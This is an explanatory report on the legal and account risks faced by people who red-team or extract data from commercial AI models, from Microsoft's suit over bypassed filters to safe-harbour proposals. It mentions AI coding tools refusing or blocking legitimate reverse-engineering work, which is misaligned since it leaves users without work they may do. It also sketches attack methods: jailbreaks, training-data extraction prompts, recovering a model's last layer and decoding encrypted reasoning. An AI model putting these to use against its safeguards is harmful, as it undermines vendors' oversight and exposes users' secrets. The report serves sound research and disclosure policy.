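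Microsoft bases its CFAA claim on how the defendants logged in. Its computers are closed to the general public, and the defendants got in without being licensed customers. A researcher with their own valid key, by contrast, is a licensed customer. Kilovaty argues that getting past a safeguard is itself access without authorisation, which would make that difference irrelevant, but Microsoft did not make this argument. It relied on a provision that covers access "without authorization" and requires both damage and loss, and it did not allege that anyone had exceeded authorised access.

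The racketeering and interference claims also depend on the stolen keys. The trespass claim mostly does too, though a tester who sent enough automated prompts to slow the service might face a similar claim.

The exception is one sentence in the circumvention claim that does not depend on a stolen key. Microsoft alleges that, besides getting past the key system, the defendants "used technical means to circumvent the normal operation of Microsoft's content filtering systems" and so reached parts of its software that it would otherwise have denied them. If a court accepted this allegation, a researcher who got past the filters from a paid account could owe at least $200 for every successful attempt.

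Microsoft's argument about the filters looks weak. Two months before Microsoft sued, the Register of Copyrights had found that such filters were unlikely to count as locks under Section 1201, because users do not have to supply anything to get through them. Microsoft's complaint reflects this problem. It follows the statute's wording for the keys, alleging that users must apply authenticating information, with Microsoft's authority, to gain access, but it makes no similar allegation about the filters.

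It is also unclear which copyrighted work the filters are supposed to protect. Microsoft claims copyright in the filtering software, but that software processes every prompt, so a user whose prompt gets through has no more access to it than a user whose prompt is blocked. The image generator is the more obvious work to protect, but paying customers can already use it.

A later ruling in another case also makes Microsoft's position harder to defend. In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein in New York dismissed a claim that OpenAI had violated Section 1201 by ignoring robots.txt files on the websites of the publisher Ziff Davis (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit*, 2025). Site owners use these files to ask automated programs not to copy a site. In the passage quoted by Barry Sookman (2025), the judge reasoned that the files were only requests, because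 a program could reach the pages without applying any information, process or treatment.

Microsoft could reply that a filter is more than a request because it blocks content. That difference is real but may not be enough, because a user whose prompt passes the filter has not applied a key or anything like one. The Virginia court is also free to disagree with the New York judge.

If filters did count as locks, researchers who publish software would face a further risk, because Section 1201 also forbids supplying tools designed mainly to get past a lock. Someone who released a program for automating jailbreaks could be liable without ever running it against Microsoft. This trafficking provision can be applied broadly. Microsoft sued Yuen under it even though it describes his version of the relay as built for Google's cloud service and does not accuse him of entering Microsoft's own computers.

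The trademark claim could in theory also apply to a researcher. Microsoft's service puts the company's name in the hidden data of each image it generates, and Microsoft argues that harmful images carrying this data could mislead people about the company's connection with the images. A researcher who published such an image as evidence, with the data intact, could face a similar claim. But Microsoft's system did make the image and attach the name, so a court might well doubt that the label is a false statement of origin.

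Authors Alliance's *Suno, Yout, Perplexity AI and §1201* (2025) criticises Section 1201 itself rather than Microsoft's complaint, arguing that the law can seriously hamper researchers' fair use rights. People accused of selling sexual images of celebrities are unlikely to get much support from researchers, but a precedent set against them could be used against researchers too. If the defendants never appear in court, a judge might accept the argument about filters without hearing a rebuttal.

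Microsoft did not sue for breach of contract, which would be the most obvious claim against a researcher with an account. Its customer agreement forbids working around technical limitations in a product, which plainly covers jailbreaking. But Microsoft told the court that when it confirms abuse, it normally emails customers and gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem, and that it may suspend them if the abuse is severe or continues. It also lets approved customers turn the filters down. Researchers could apply for this to study the underlying model, but it would not help them test whether the filters work.

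## Academic researchers who extracted data from commercial models

Researchers at universities and AI companies have also extracted things from commercial models that the vendors meant to keep secret. In three papers published between 2023 and 2026, they recovered training data, part of a model and hidden reasoning. Unlike the people Microsoft sued, the researchers paid for their own access and told the vendors before they published.

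### Training data from ChatGPT

Language models learn from huge collections of text and memorise some passages word for word. These collections can include personal or copyrighted material, and vendors often keep them secret. On 11 July 2023, a team based mostly at Google DeepMind found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce some of its training text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes what the team recovered and how they checked it.

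ChatGPT had seemed unusually unlikely to reproduce memorised text. When the team gave it random snippets to continue, only 0.02% of its output matched text from the web. They then found a kind of prompt that made it drop its chatbot style and sometimes produce memorised text. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, including paragraphs from novels, complete poems, code and the personal details of dozens of people. They estimated that a larger budget would yield more than ten times as much.

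The team could not compare these passages with OpenAI's training data, so they used nine terabytes of text from four public collections that developers use to train language models. They counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) matched exactly. They chose that threshold after measuring how much recent news articles overlap with older text by chance. Excluding quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

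When the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 samples of ChatGPT's output, they found 150 on the web, while the automatic check had found 70, so the total of 10,000 is probably an undercount. A match shows only that the text was on the web, not that OpenAI trained on that copy of it, but a chance match of that length is very unlikely.

Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the attack on 30 August, seven weeks after discovering it, and then waited 90 days before publishing, in line with common practice in computer security. Several other people had stumbled on the same trick in early August, and at least one had posted about it, without realising that the strange output was training data. The team had not realised this at first either, which may explain part of the seven-week delay.

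In the paper, the team thanks OpenAI for its "collaboration in mitigating the vulnerability". Mitigation was probably all OpenAI could offer quickly. It could stop the prompt from working, but the team's tests suggested that the memorised text would still be in the model, because the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot does not erase it.

### Part of a model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, the second team (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) extracted the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. Most of this team also worked at Google DeepMind, but one member worked at OpenAI.

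The last layer turns a model's internal state, which is a list of numbers, into a score for every token that could come next. The length of this list is the model's width. A model with a width of 2,000 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens produces 100,000 scores for each prompt, but computes them all from only 2,000 numbers. After about 2,000 prompts, each new set of scores is therefore a combination of earlier sets, and the number of prompts at which this starts reveals the width. With further calculation, the team could recover the layer itself, apart from a mathematical ambiguity that no number of queries can remove.

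Width is commercially sensitive because it tends to rise with a model's total size, which OpenAI and Google did not disclose. The team found that ada had a width of 1,024 and babbage 2,048. They also measured the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, a more capable model, for under $200. They estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000, but did not do it. The last layer is a small part of a model and far from enough to rebuild it.

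Carlini and colleagues obtained OpenAI's approval before extracting any layers from its models. They didn't need approval earlier because they could develop the method on openly available models such as LLaMA, where anyone can check the answer. After the attack, OpenAI helped them confirm that it had worked, and they deleted all the data they had obtained. They published the method but withheld the width of gpt-3.5-turbo.

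The researchers also disclosed the attack to every service they knew to be vulnerable, and to several that were not, in case a variant worked there. The attack relied on features of the vendors' APIs, the interfaces through which customers' software uses a model. These features let customers see and adjust the probabilities behind a model's choice of words. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive.

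### Hidden reasoning at three vendors

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Vendors show users a summary at most, partly so that competitors cannot train on the full text. But they also send an encrypted copy of the full text to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request so that the vendor does not have to store it. In August 2026, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues announced in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that they had read the hidden reasoning of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

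The cryptographer Matthew Green had already warned two of the three vendors, OpenAI and Anthropic, about a weakness he had found in how they protected the encrypted copies. He reported it through their bug bounties. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, Green (2026) recounts that OpenAI called his report unreproducible, and that he sent the company his scripts too late. Anthropic said it saw no security implications but might add a warning to its developer documentation. Green thought Anthropic's decision was fine because he had not managed to extract anything important. He took the two replies as permission to publish and did so in May, partly hoping that someone else would get further.

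Panfilov and colleagues got further, decoding reasoning from other people's sessions as well as their own. They collected 6,708 records of AI agents at work that people had posted on GitHub and Hugging Face, and decoded 315,320 blocks of encrypted reasoning from them. Anyone who posts such a record can remove passwords from the readable text, but not from the encrypted part. Some of the blocks came from benchmark tests with invented people, but the sessions of real users contained 704 private items, including 62 API keys and 33 passwords. Of the 704 items, 64 appeared nowhere in the readable text.

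Before publishing, the team sent full details and the first results of this search to the three vendors, as well as to Microsoft and Hugging Face. According to Assodigitale's *Ricercatori estraggono il ragionamento nascosto dei modelli IA*, the vendors learned of the problem only a month before the news came out. All three acknowledged the report, and the attack then stopped working. They had much less time than the 90 days OpenAI had in 2023, but there was less reason to delay once the fixes were in place.

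Vendors that had been largely unconcerned in May were fixing the problem within weeks of the second report. In a blog post about the work, Panfilov and colleagues take the quick response as proof that the flaw was serious. The response also suggests that a working demonstration matters a great deal, since Green had described a weakness that might be dangerous, while the second team could show the vendors real passwords.

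Anthropic's spokesman, Michael Aciman, told reporters that the company was developing short-term measures. He stressed that the researchers had not recovered encryption keys, entered Anthropic's infrastructure or taken personal data from its systems. That is consistent with the paper, since the personal data came from records that users had posted themselves. But those users could not check the encrypted text because they could not read it. Google and OpenAI did not comment. According to Assodigitale, Panfilov maintains that some reasoning can still be extracted and that only redesigning the APIs would remove the risk entirely.

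### OpenAI's warnings over o1

OpenAI responded very differently in September 2024, when users tried to see the hidden reasoning of its new model, o1. The company had given its reasons for hiding the raw text in the launch announcement, including user experience, "competitive advantage" and keeping an unaltered record for its own monitoring (eDiscovery Today, *OpenAI Has Threatened to Ban Users*, 2024).

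Some users tried jailbreaks and prompt injection, and others apparently just asked the model about its reasoning. 80 Level reported that OpenAI emailed them, telling them to "halt this activity" and threatening to take away their access to the model. Marco Figueroa, who managed Mozilla's bug bounty for generative AI, received one of the emails and complained about it on Twitter. According to an undated OpenAI help page, users who continue after a warning can lose their accounts permanently, but they can appeal through a link in the email.

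Landymore pointed out in Futurism that the policy was a problem for red teamers. The developer Simon Willison objected on behalf of people who build software on these models. He wanted to see how a model had handled a complex prompt, and called the secrecy "a big step backwards".

OpenAI had a commercial reason to be suspicious of everyone who tried to uncover its model's reasoning. Still, a warning that treats a question about the reasoning like an attempt to extract it is poorly targeted, because it is likely to deter curious customers and researchers who use their own names, but not someone who can open another account.

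### Copying through false accounts

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic alleges that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic says they did this for distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. It accepts that distillation is a legitimate method, which vendors routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects that these companies used it on a competitor's model, in breach of Anthropic's terms and regional restrictions.

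AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax and 3.4 million to Moonshot, mostly aimed at coding and the use of software tools. DeepSeek had only about 150,000, which targeted Claude's reasoning. According to a summary on the site xskill, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic's response included classifiers to detect copying, stricter account checks and sharing information with other AI companies.

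All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the three companies it accuses. None of them had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Fortune (2026) treated the affair partly as a dispute over the line between theft and standard industry practice. People who see nothing wrong with distillation might still object to the use of thousands of fraudulent accounts.

### What separates research from theft

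Scale is the most obvious difference between researchers and attackers, since no researcher needs 16 million exchanges to prove a point. But judging by scale alone would misclassify some cases, because research can be large too. Panfilov and colleagues decoded about twice as many blocks of reasoning as DeepSeek allegedly had exchanges with Claude, although the comparison is rough because other people had already paid to generate those blocks.

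The purpose of an extraction matters more, but outsiders find it hard to judge. Most of the people who extracted parts of OpenAI's models worked for one of its main competitors, and the width of a rival's model is useful to know. Panfilov and colleagues used some of the reasoning they had extracted to look for signs of copying, but a competitor could have used the same text to train a model. They found that Kimi K3, a Moonshot model, shifted towards Claude's style when they started it off with a fragment of Claude's reasoning. Assodigitale notes that this does not prove that Moonshot copied Claude.

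The data people keep is better evidence of their intent. Distillation requires keeping the model's outputs, because they are the training data. A researcher needs to keep only enough to support the finding, and Carlini and colleagues deleted even that. The test's weakness is that the vendor has to take the researcher's word for the deletion.

A vendor knows for certain whether anyone has told it about an attack. All three research teams gave the vendors enough information to prevent a repeat of it, which a copier would never do. However, a report arrives only after the test, and the vendor may have to decide what to do about an account before then. In the meantime, it can look for concealment, such as clusters of accounts under false names, and ask people who they are. While Green was working on his experiments, OpenAI's coding tool stopped until he submitted pictures of his driving licence,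 which he did. An identity check is a better response to ambiguous behaviour than the o1 emails, although it excludes researchers who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

### Testing first and telling later

The teams had to do some testing before they had any flaws to report. Nasr and colleagues also showed that the standard test for memorisation was not enough. They gave ChatGPT the beginnings of 1,000 long passages that it had already reproduced, and it completed only 3.5% of them correctly. A vendor that relied on this test would have concluded that the model had memorised very little. The team published its findings to warn other developers not to use such models for privacy-sensitive work without extreme safeguards.

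But these reasons do not justify every step, because extraction can also harm the people whose details are in the text, and the vendor cannot consent for them. Nasr and colleagues found memorised personal details in 16.9% of a sample of 15,000 ChatGPT outputs. The harm was limited because the details were already in public collections of web text, which the team used to confirm them. Even so, someone whose email signature is on an obscure web page has not agreed to let a chatbot repeat it to strangers.

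The passwords that Panfilov and colleagues recovered raise a harder problem, because nobody had been able to read them before. The team worked in an isolated environment and reports that it deleted all the secrets as soon as software had classified and counted them. Yet the paper includes an example containing real API keys, with only the last five characters of each masked. The team relied on the vendors and platforms to protect the people affected. Deleting the secrets kept them from leaking again but made it harder to warn their owners directly.

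The search was also larger than necessary. The reasoning from the team's own sessions was enough to prove that the attack worked, and OpenAI's bounty rule would have required them to stop at the first stranger's password. There is a good argument for going further, since one password does not show how common the problem is, but a random sample of 10,000 blocks would have been enough for a rough estimate. About 0.3% of the blocks contained something private, so the sample would have turned up around 30 such blocks and exposed far fewer people.

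Asking first would have affected the three projects differently. An earlier report in 2023 would have given OpenAI up to seven more weeks to respond, but with weaker evidence, since the team did not yet understand what it had found. Green's experience suggests that a request in 2026 without a demonstration would have achieved nothing. If the second team had reported the flaw as soon as they could read their own reasoning, the vendors might have fixed it before anyone searched the public records. The researchers would have handled fewer strangers' secrets, but users would have had less reason to replace the passwords and keys in records they had already posted.

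Carlini and colleagues asked OpenAI for permission before the most intrusive step, and they lost little by doing so. They still published, both vendors changed their services, and asking got them OpenAI's help in confirming the result. Their case was easier than most because the information they wanted belonged to OpenAI and contained no personal data, and because they had a colleague at the company. A student with no contacts there might have waited months for an answer or been refused without anyone else hearing about it.

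## Midjourney's account suspensions and the call for a safe harbour

In December 2023 Midjourney, which runs an AI image generator, banned Reid Southen, an illustrator and film concept artist who has worked for Marvel. Southen had shown that the generator's newest version could reproduce scenes from films. He posted a video of his experiments on X and accused the company of using copyrighted work without a licence. The Decoder reported that, according to Southen, Midjourney deleted some of his images, closed his account and removed him from its group on Discord, the chat service where customers use the generator. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, called this retaliation and took it as a sign of guilt.

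Other people soon got similar results. When The Decoder asked Midjourney for a film still of Gandalf, two of the images looked close to the original character. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, the New York Times asked for a "popular movie screencap" and got an image of Iron Man, although the prompt named no film or character. Southen and Marcus went on testing together and also tried OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Their *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* showed that Midjourney could produce recognisable actors and characters from films, television and video games.

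Midjourney suspended Southen several times without warning or explanation, according to Longpre and colleagues. Southen is one of the paper's 23 authors, so this is largely his own version of events. Midjourney gave no refunds, and such suspensions cost users hundreds of dollars, according to the paper. The company also blocked the credit cards and email addresses of people it had banned, which made it difficult to open a new account.

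Midjourney also changed its terms of service. Longpre and colleagues describe the change as a threat of suspension or legal action against this kind of research, but the clause they quote covers only customers who knowingly infringe someone's intellectual property and cost Midjourney money by doing so. Midjourney warns them that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Southen's tests might not infringe anything, since he made the images to criticise the product, but a tester who deliberately produces a copy of a film scene would be rash to ignore the clause. The studios eventually sued Midjourney, not its users. Georgetown Law describes a suit over the characters of Disney, Universal and DreamWorks, in which the studios allege, with numerous examples, that Midjourney can reliably generate near-copies of official artwork.

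Tim Boucher, a Canadian artist, lost his account in a similar way. He had asked Midjourney for pictures of a "dystopian resort" and found by accident that it would produce nude images. He told the Daily Dot that Midjourney permanently deleted his account less than 24 hours after an article about this appeared. He asked for a refund and access to his earlier images, and he requested his data and the reason for the ban under Canadian privacy law. He had received no answer when The Debrief published his story.

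Both bans came soon after publicity, so retaliation is plausible but not certain. Midjourney gave no explanation and might have found some other breach of its rules. The two men's testing was mild compared with the cases of extraction and theft, because they looked only at images the generator had made for them. However, they made their findings public, and neither seems to have given Midjourney time to fix anything first.

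In February 2024, OpenAI made a harsher accusation, claiming that the New York Times had paid someone to "hack" its products. The newspaper had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, using as evidence articles that it had got ChatGPT to reproduce. OpenAI's claim was part of its request that the court dismiss parts of the case. The Times's lawyer replied that the newspaper had simply used the products to look for evidence of copying. Longpre and colleagues take the episode as evidence that researchers face a real legal risk. The evidence is limited, because OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit and did not sue the Times for hacking.

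### What seven companies promised researchers

Longpre and colleagues proposed that vendors protect researchers from both lawsuits and account suspensions. They first compared the policies of seven companies in early 2024, checking whether each company offered researchers any legal protection and how it treated users it suspected of breaking the rules.

| Company | Legal protection for testers | Explained how it enforced its rules | Gave users any reason for enforcement | Had an appeals process |
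|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and academic research on model safety | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | None | Little or not at all | Some | No |
| Anthropic | Security research only, at its own discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | None | Little or not at all | Some | Yes |
| Meta | Security research only, at its own discretion | Little or not at all | No | No |
| Midjourney | None | Little or not at all | No | Yes |
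| Cohere | Allowed adversarial testing if testers reported harmful outputs immediately | Little or not at all | No | No |

Midjourney was one of only three companies with an appeals process, but an appeal is hard to write when the company has not told the user what they did wrong. No company in the table both gave reasons and explained its enforcement in detail.

The paper reports suspensions during public interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney suspended the most researchers. OpenAI was often lax, and many researchers tested its models despite their doubts. The paper gives few details of these cases, to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot check whether each suspension was a mistake.

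The authors also concluded, from informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues, that fear of suspension affected what people studied. A researcher might choose a harmless test over a realistic one, or text over images, because a lost account would also stop their other projects. Much of the work used Meta's Llama models, which researchers could download and test on their own computers without risking an account. People were unsure how much to publish, and some shared findings only with close contacts. The authors concede that they heard only from people who had chosen to do safety research, so they could not count those who had given up or never started.

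This is weak evidence for the size of the problem, but it fits the Register of Copyrights' conclusion later that year that the obstacle was the vendors' control over access. She reached that conclusion when she rejected an exemption from Section 1201.

### The two promises

Under the proposed legal safe harbour, a vendor would promise not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under Section 1201 and waive any terms of service that forbid the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the vendor would state that the research was done in good faith. The promise would cover research into any behaviour that the vendor's usage policy disallows, so someone testing for hate speech would have the same protection as someone testing for leaked passwords.

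Longpre and colleagues wanted good faith judged by a standard that researchers could defend in court, based on what they had actually done, rather than by the vendor alone. Anthropic and Meta both reserved the right to be the sole judge in early 2024, so they could offer protection and then deny it to a researcher whose findings embarrassed them. Because a vendor's promise would bind only that vendor, Longpre and colleagues also asked governments to issue guidance or pass laws for tests that could be criminal, as the Justice Department had partly done in its 2022 charging policy.

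The technical safe harbour deals with the more common problem of account suspension. A vendor would make reasonable efforts not to penalise the accounts of good-faith researchers, and would restore any it closed by mistake. It could not restrict research merely because the results might harm its interests. It would also have to provide a transparent appeals process and an access programme with independent reviewers.

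In return, researchers would accept all the duties that already apply to security testing. They would test only the systems in scope, avoid disrupting the service and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across someone else's data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

If Southen posted his results without first telling Midjourney, he would have broken the confidentiality rule, and the company could have argued that the safe harbour did not cover him. The usual 90-day delay also makes less sense for his finding than for a software bug. Midjourney could perhaps block some prompts in that time, but it could not retrain the model, and film studios had an interest in knowing sooner.

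### Who would decide

To offer a technical safe harbour, a vendor needs a way to tell researchers from attackers while their accounts are still open. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to do this without leaving the decision to the vendor.

A trusted organisation, such as a university or non-profit group, could approve researchers in advance. The vendor would give the organisation API keys, and the organisation would decide who could use them. The vendor could trace any misuse to the organisation, which would be responsible for it. Meta had already used a similar arrangement to give researchers access to its social media data, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary. "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" recommends that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government pilot programme, help choose the organisations, because a vendor choosing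 alone might pick a few friendly partners and leave out its critics.

The other option is to review suspensions after they happen. Researchers would register a project before starting, giving their names, API key, institution, timetable and the prohibited topics they planned to test. If the vendor's systems flagged an unregistered account, the vendor could suspend it. If the researcher had registered, the vendor would check whether a recognised institution backed the account, whether the prompts matched the plan, and whether the researcher had broken the disclosure rules. A researcher could appeal against a suspension, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a proposed time limit of about 30 days.

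Registration would make false claims harder, because an attacker would have to invent a project in advance and find an institution willing to vouch for it. But Southen, a working artist, discovered the problem by using the product, and Boucher was not looking for a flaw at all. Neither had an obvious institution to vouch for him. Of the two promises, the technical safe harbour would have helped both men more, but the proposed way of running it suits universities much better than individuals.

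Some vendors already had programmes for outside researchers. Longpre and colleagues praise these programmes, especially when they provide free credits, but think them inadequate because companies choose the participants and may favour people who share their values. They add that applicants with friends inside the company seem to do better, that others may never hear they have been turned down, and that the programmes have too little money and staff. Longpre and colleagues also emailed OpenAI to ask how its usage policy applied to research, and nobody answered.

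OpenAI also has a network of outside red teamers. CyberScoop reported that the company commissions their work and decides which members to use, some for as little as five to ten hours a year. These testers can find serious flaws, but unlike independent researchers, they cannot decide to investigate something that OpenAI would prefer to leave alone.

### The open letter and the companies' answers

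The group published its paper in March 2024 together with an open letter. According to ARVA, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, which helped write the letter, its main points are that the public needs independent evaluation of powerful AI systems, that company policies can discourage it, and that companies should offer researchers basic protection and fairer access. That June, three of the group's members took the argument to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024). They pointed out that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security researchers but had not done the same for AI safety research.

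In January 2024, before the letter came out, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the paper. Longpre and colleagues considered this the closest existing policy to what they wanted, but found its limits unclear. One such limit is the word "academic", which may exclude researchers without a university post.

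Google has addressed the conflict between its usage policy and its bounty rules. It explains in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI has an exception for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic work. Researchers who want a reward must give Google time to fix a flaw, but the company says it does not try to control what they disclose: "we buy bugs, not silence". Southen might have had an argument under such an exception. Google would still decide whether a particular test was scientific or artistic.

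In the 7 May 2026 version of its bounty rules, Anthropic has kept the clause the authors objected to most, which reserves "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher is acting in good faith. Anthropic will generally presume good faith if the researcher follows the rules. It promises not to take legal action against such a researcher but makes no similar promise about accounts. The programme excludes jailbreaks and harmful outputs, which researchers can report to a separate email address.

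The same rules do give Anthropic a practical way to recognise testers before it suspends anyone. Participants must open their test accounts with an email address from HackerOne, the company that hosts the programme, and add their HackerOne username to every request. This is a simple form of the registration that Longpre and colleagues proposed, without involving a university. An attacker could sign up too, but would be labelling their own traffic for the vendor.

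### Reporting a flaw to several vendors

A safe harbour protects the tester but does not get the report to everyone who needs it. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and a group that included software security and legal specialists proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, with common rules for researchers. They also wanted vendors to run disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of flaws and offer legal safe harbours, and they called for shared infrastructure to pass each report to all the companies the flaw might affect.

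A standard form would make reports easier to reproduce and save researchers from filling in a different one for each vendor. Central distribution would help most when the same attack works on several models. The Whisper Leak researchers had to contact 28 providers themselves, which a coordinator could have done for them. The coordinator could not have forced a reply from the providers that didn't answer, but they would have found it harder to ignore a body that dealt with the whole industry than a few researchers with a deadline.

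Sharing reports also increases the risk of a leak, because more companies receive details of an unfixed flaw. Some of them will be competitors of the vendor where the researcher found it. A coordinator would need rules about who received the full method and who got only a warning. Central reporting also would not give a researcher permission to try the same attack on other vendors' models.

### HackerOne's standard promise

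If many vendors adopted the same promise, researchers would not have to study each company's terms before such a test. HackerOne (2026) announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January for this purpose and offers it to its customers.

HackerOne starts from the Justice Department's definition of good-faith research, which requires researchers to use their findings mainly to improve security or safety. In its guide for customers, HackerOne says the AI version also covers tests of model behaviour, unintended outputs and ways to bypass safety measures, even if these tests would not count as traditional security research.

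A company that adopts the safe harbour grants researchers limited exemptions from its terms of service, promises not to take legal action against them, and agrees to support them if a third party pursues them over authorised work. HackerOne says protection should apply to good-faith research from the start, including work done before the researcher submits a report or accepts any terms. The company should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and if the two disagree, they should look to common practice in security research. The company also cannot withdraw the protection retroactively after a dispute.

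This safe harbour answers the main objection that Longpre and colleagues had to earlier ones, but it only partly meets their other demand, because the published promises do not include keeping accounts open. An exemption from the terms of service would remove the usual reason for closing an account, but a researcher suspended by an automated system would still need someone at the company to restore the account. Adopting the safe harbour also does not change a programme's scope, so a company can welcome AI research in principle and still accept reports about very few of its systems.

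HackerOne's announcement of its AI safe harbour does not name any company that had adopted it. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but the AI safe harbour field is blank in a May 2026 record of its programme, and Anthropic's claim to sole discretion conflicts with HackerOne's guidance. This suggests, but does not prove, that Anthropic had not adopted the safe harbour by then. OpenAI launched its bounty with Bugcrowd, a competitor of HackerOne. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI responded when CyberScoop asked about the framework.

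HackerOne has a commercial reason to promote the AI safe harbour. It sells bug bounties and AI red teaming, which both depend on outsiders willing to test its customers' products. Companies that adopt the safe harbour also get a badge on their HackerOne page, which may attract more researchers. This commercial interest doesn't make the promise less useful to researchers. It may explain why HackerOne recommends the AI safe harbour but leaves customers to switch it on, while its older safe harbour for security research is on by default in new programmes.

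The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers some testers stronger protection. Companies can sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its chapter on safety and security agree not to retaliate, by legal or technical means, against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. This covers account suspensions as well as lawsuits. In return, the evaluators must protect users' data, avoid disrupting the service and follow the company's disclosure procedure. But the protection applies only to evaluators whom the company has given access for testing, and the chapter concerns large-scale risks from the most advanced models, so it would not have helped an artist who checked a commercial image generator for copies of films.

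### Whether attackers could use the same protection

Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbour would not protect an attacker who merely claimed to be a researcher, because protection depends on conduct, which the vendor can judge afterwards. Someone who sold stolen access or used a jailbreak to commit fraud would have broken the rules and would not be protected. The members of Storm-2139, for example, could not have qualified, because they used other people's keys and sold what they obtained.

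This argument is convincing for lawsuits. A vendor loses little by promising not to sue people who have harmed nobody, and it can still sue the rest once it has the evidence. The argument is harder to apply to account suspensions because they are meant to prevent harm. If a vendor leaves an account open while it investigates, an attacker may finish the attack.

OpenAI faced this kind of risk in 2025, when people who appeared to belong to Russian-speaking criminal groups used ChatGPT to develop malware, including tools for stealing passwords. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) says the company linked the accounts to these groups because their users posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel. Without that evidence, a request for help with a malware component could equally have come from someone writing a defence against it. OpenAI was right to close the accounts quickly, and a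 rule requiring it to wait 30 days for an appeal would have been a bad one.

Under the scheme Longpre and colleagues propose, a vendor could still immediately suspend any flagged account that was unregistered, and could suspend a registered one if concerns remained. Researchers would get an explanation and a fair chance of recovering their accounts. An attacker would gain little from this, since an appeal means answering questions about who they are and what they were doing. Longpre and colleagues accept that others may weigh the risks differently, and they call for more evidence on those risks.

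### A ban for research on a television

On 23 October 2026 OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher known as log4j, who had not been testing its models. About two days earlier he had begun posting about his own Samsung television. He had become suspicious of its advertising and taken the set apart to gain full control of its software. According to CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan" chỉ vì* (2026), he claimed that the $3,000 television had an always-on voice service, mapped his home network and sent data to Samsung and about 400 partners. Nobody has independently confirmed these claims, and Samsung has not commented on them.

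OpenAI's email cited "Cyber Abuse" and had an appeal button, but did not specify which activity broke the rules. The researcher says the ban cost him about $500. He says he never used OpenAI's models to look for or exploit vulnerabilities, and had only reverse-engineered software (taken finished programs apart to learn how they work) on his own machine.

It is unclear whether the television had anything to do with the ban. His post announcing the ban did not mention the set, and he said elsewhere that he had been working on various programs. OpenAI has not confirmed what its systems flagged. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* likewise found no evidence that work on televisions had triggered the restrictions users reported. It also describes complaints that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, was refusing to help people take software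 apart.

Tarun Gogineni, an engineer at OpenAI, responded on X that nobody should lose an account simply for reverse-engineering a device. He said that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, does not prohibit it, that the blocks were mostly an unintended result of difficult decisions about where to set safety limits, and that the company was fixing the problem. This was more helpful than any answer Southen got from Midjourney, but it came from one engineer, and OpenAI had not published an official rule. Another user had asked the company to state whether customers with ordinary accounts could study devices they owned, and had received no public reply when CafeF published its article.

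Other users' stories suggest that appeals were unpredictable. One user said OpenAI rejected an appeal in under an hour with a standard message. Another claimed to have regained an account within about 20 minutes after appealing repeatedly. Nobody has verified either story, and OpenAI has published no figures on such bans.

The safe harbours would not have protected log4j, because they cover research into the vendor's own AI system, and he was using OpenAI's model to study a Samsung television. OpenAI could decide whether its model should help him, but it could not have authorised him to test Samsung's software. He owned the television, but the model could not verify that, and an attacker planning to break into other people's televisions might begin with the same questions. The procedures that Longpre and colleagues proposed would have helped him more than the legal promise. If OpenAI had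 told him what its systems flagged, he could have explained the work or stopped.

### Vetted access for security professionals

Vendors increasingly deal with this uncertainty by asking security professionals to prove who they are. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, which began in February 2026, its models refuse verified defenders less often when they analyse malware or reverse-engineer software. OpenAI also runs Daybreak, a programme for approved defenders with two levels of access. The higher level includes GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for security work. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of advanced security requests, such as combining several flaws into a working attack, while the ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%.

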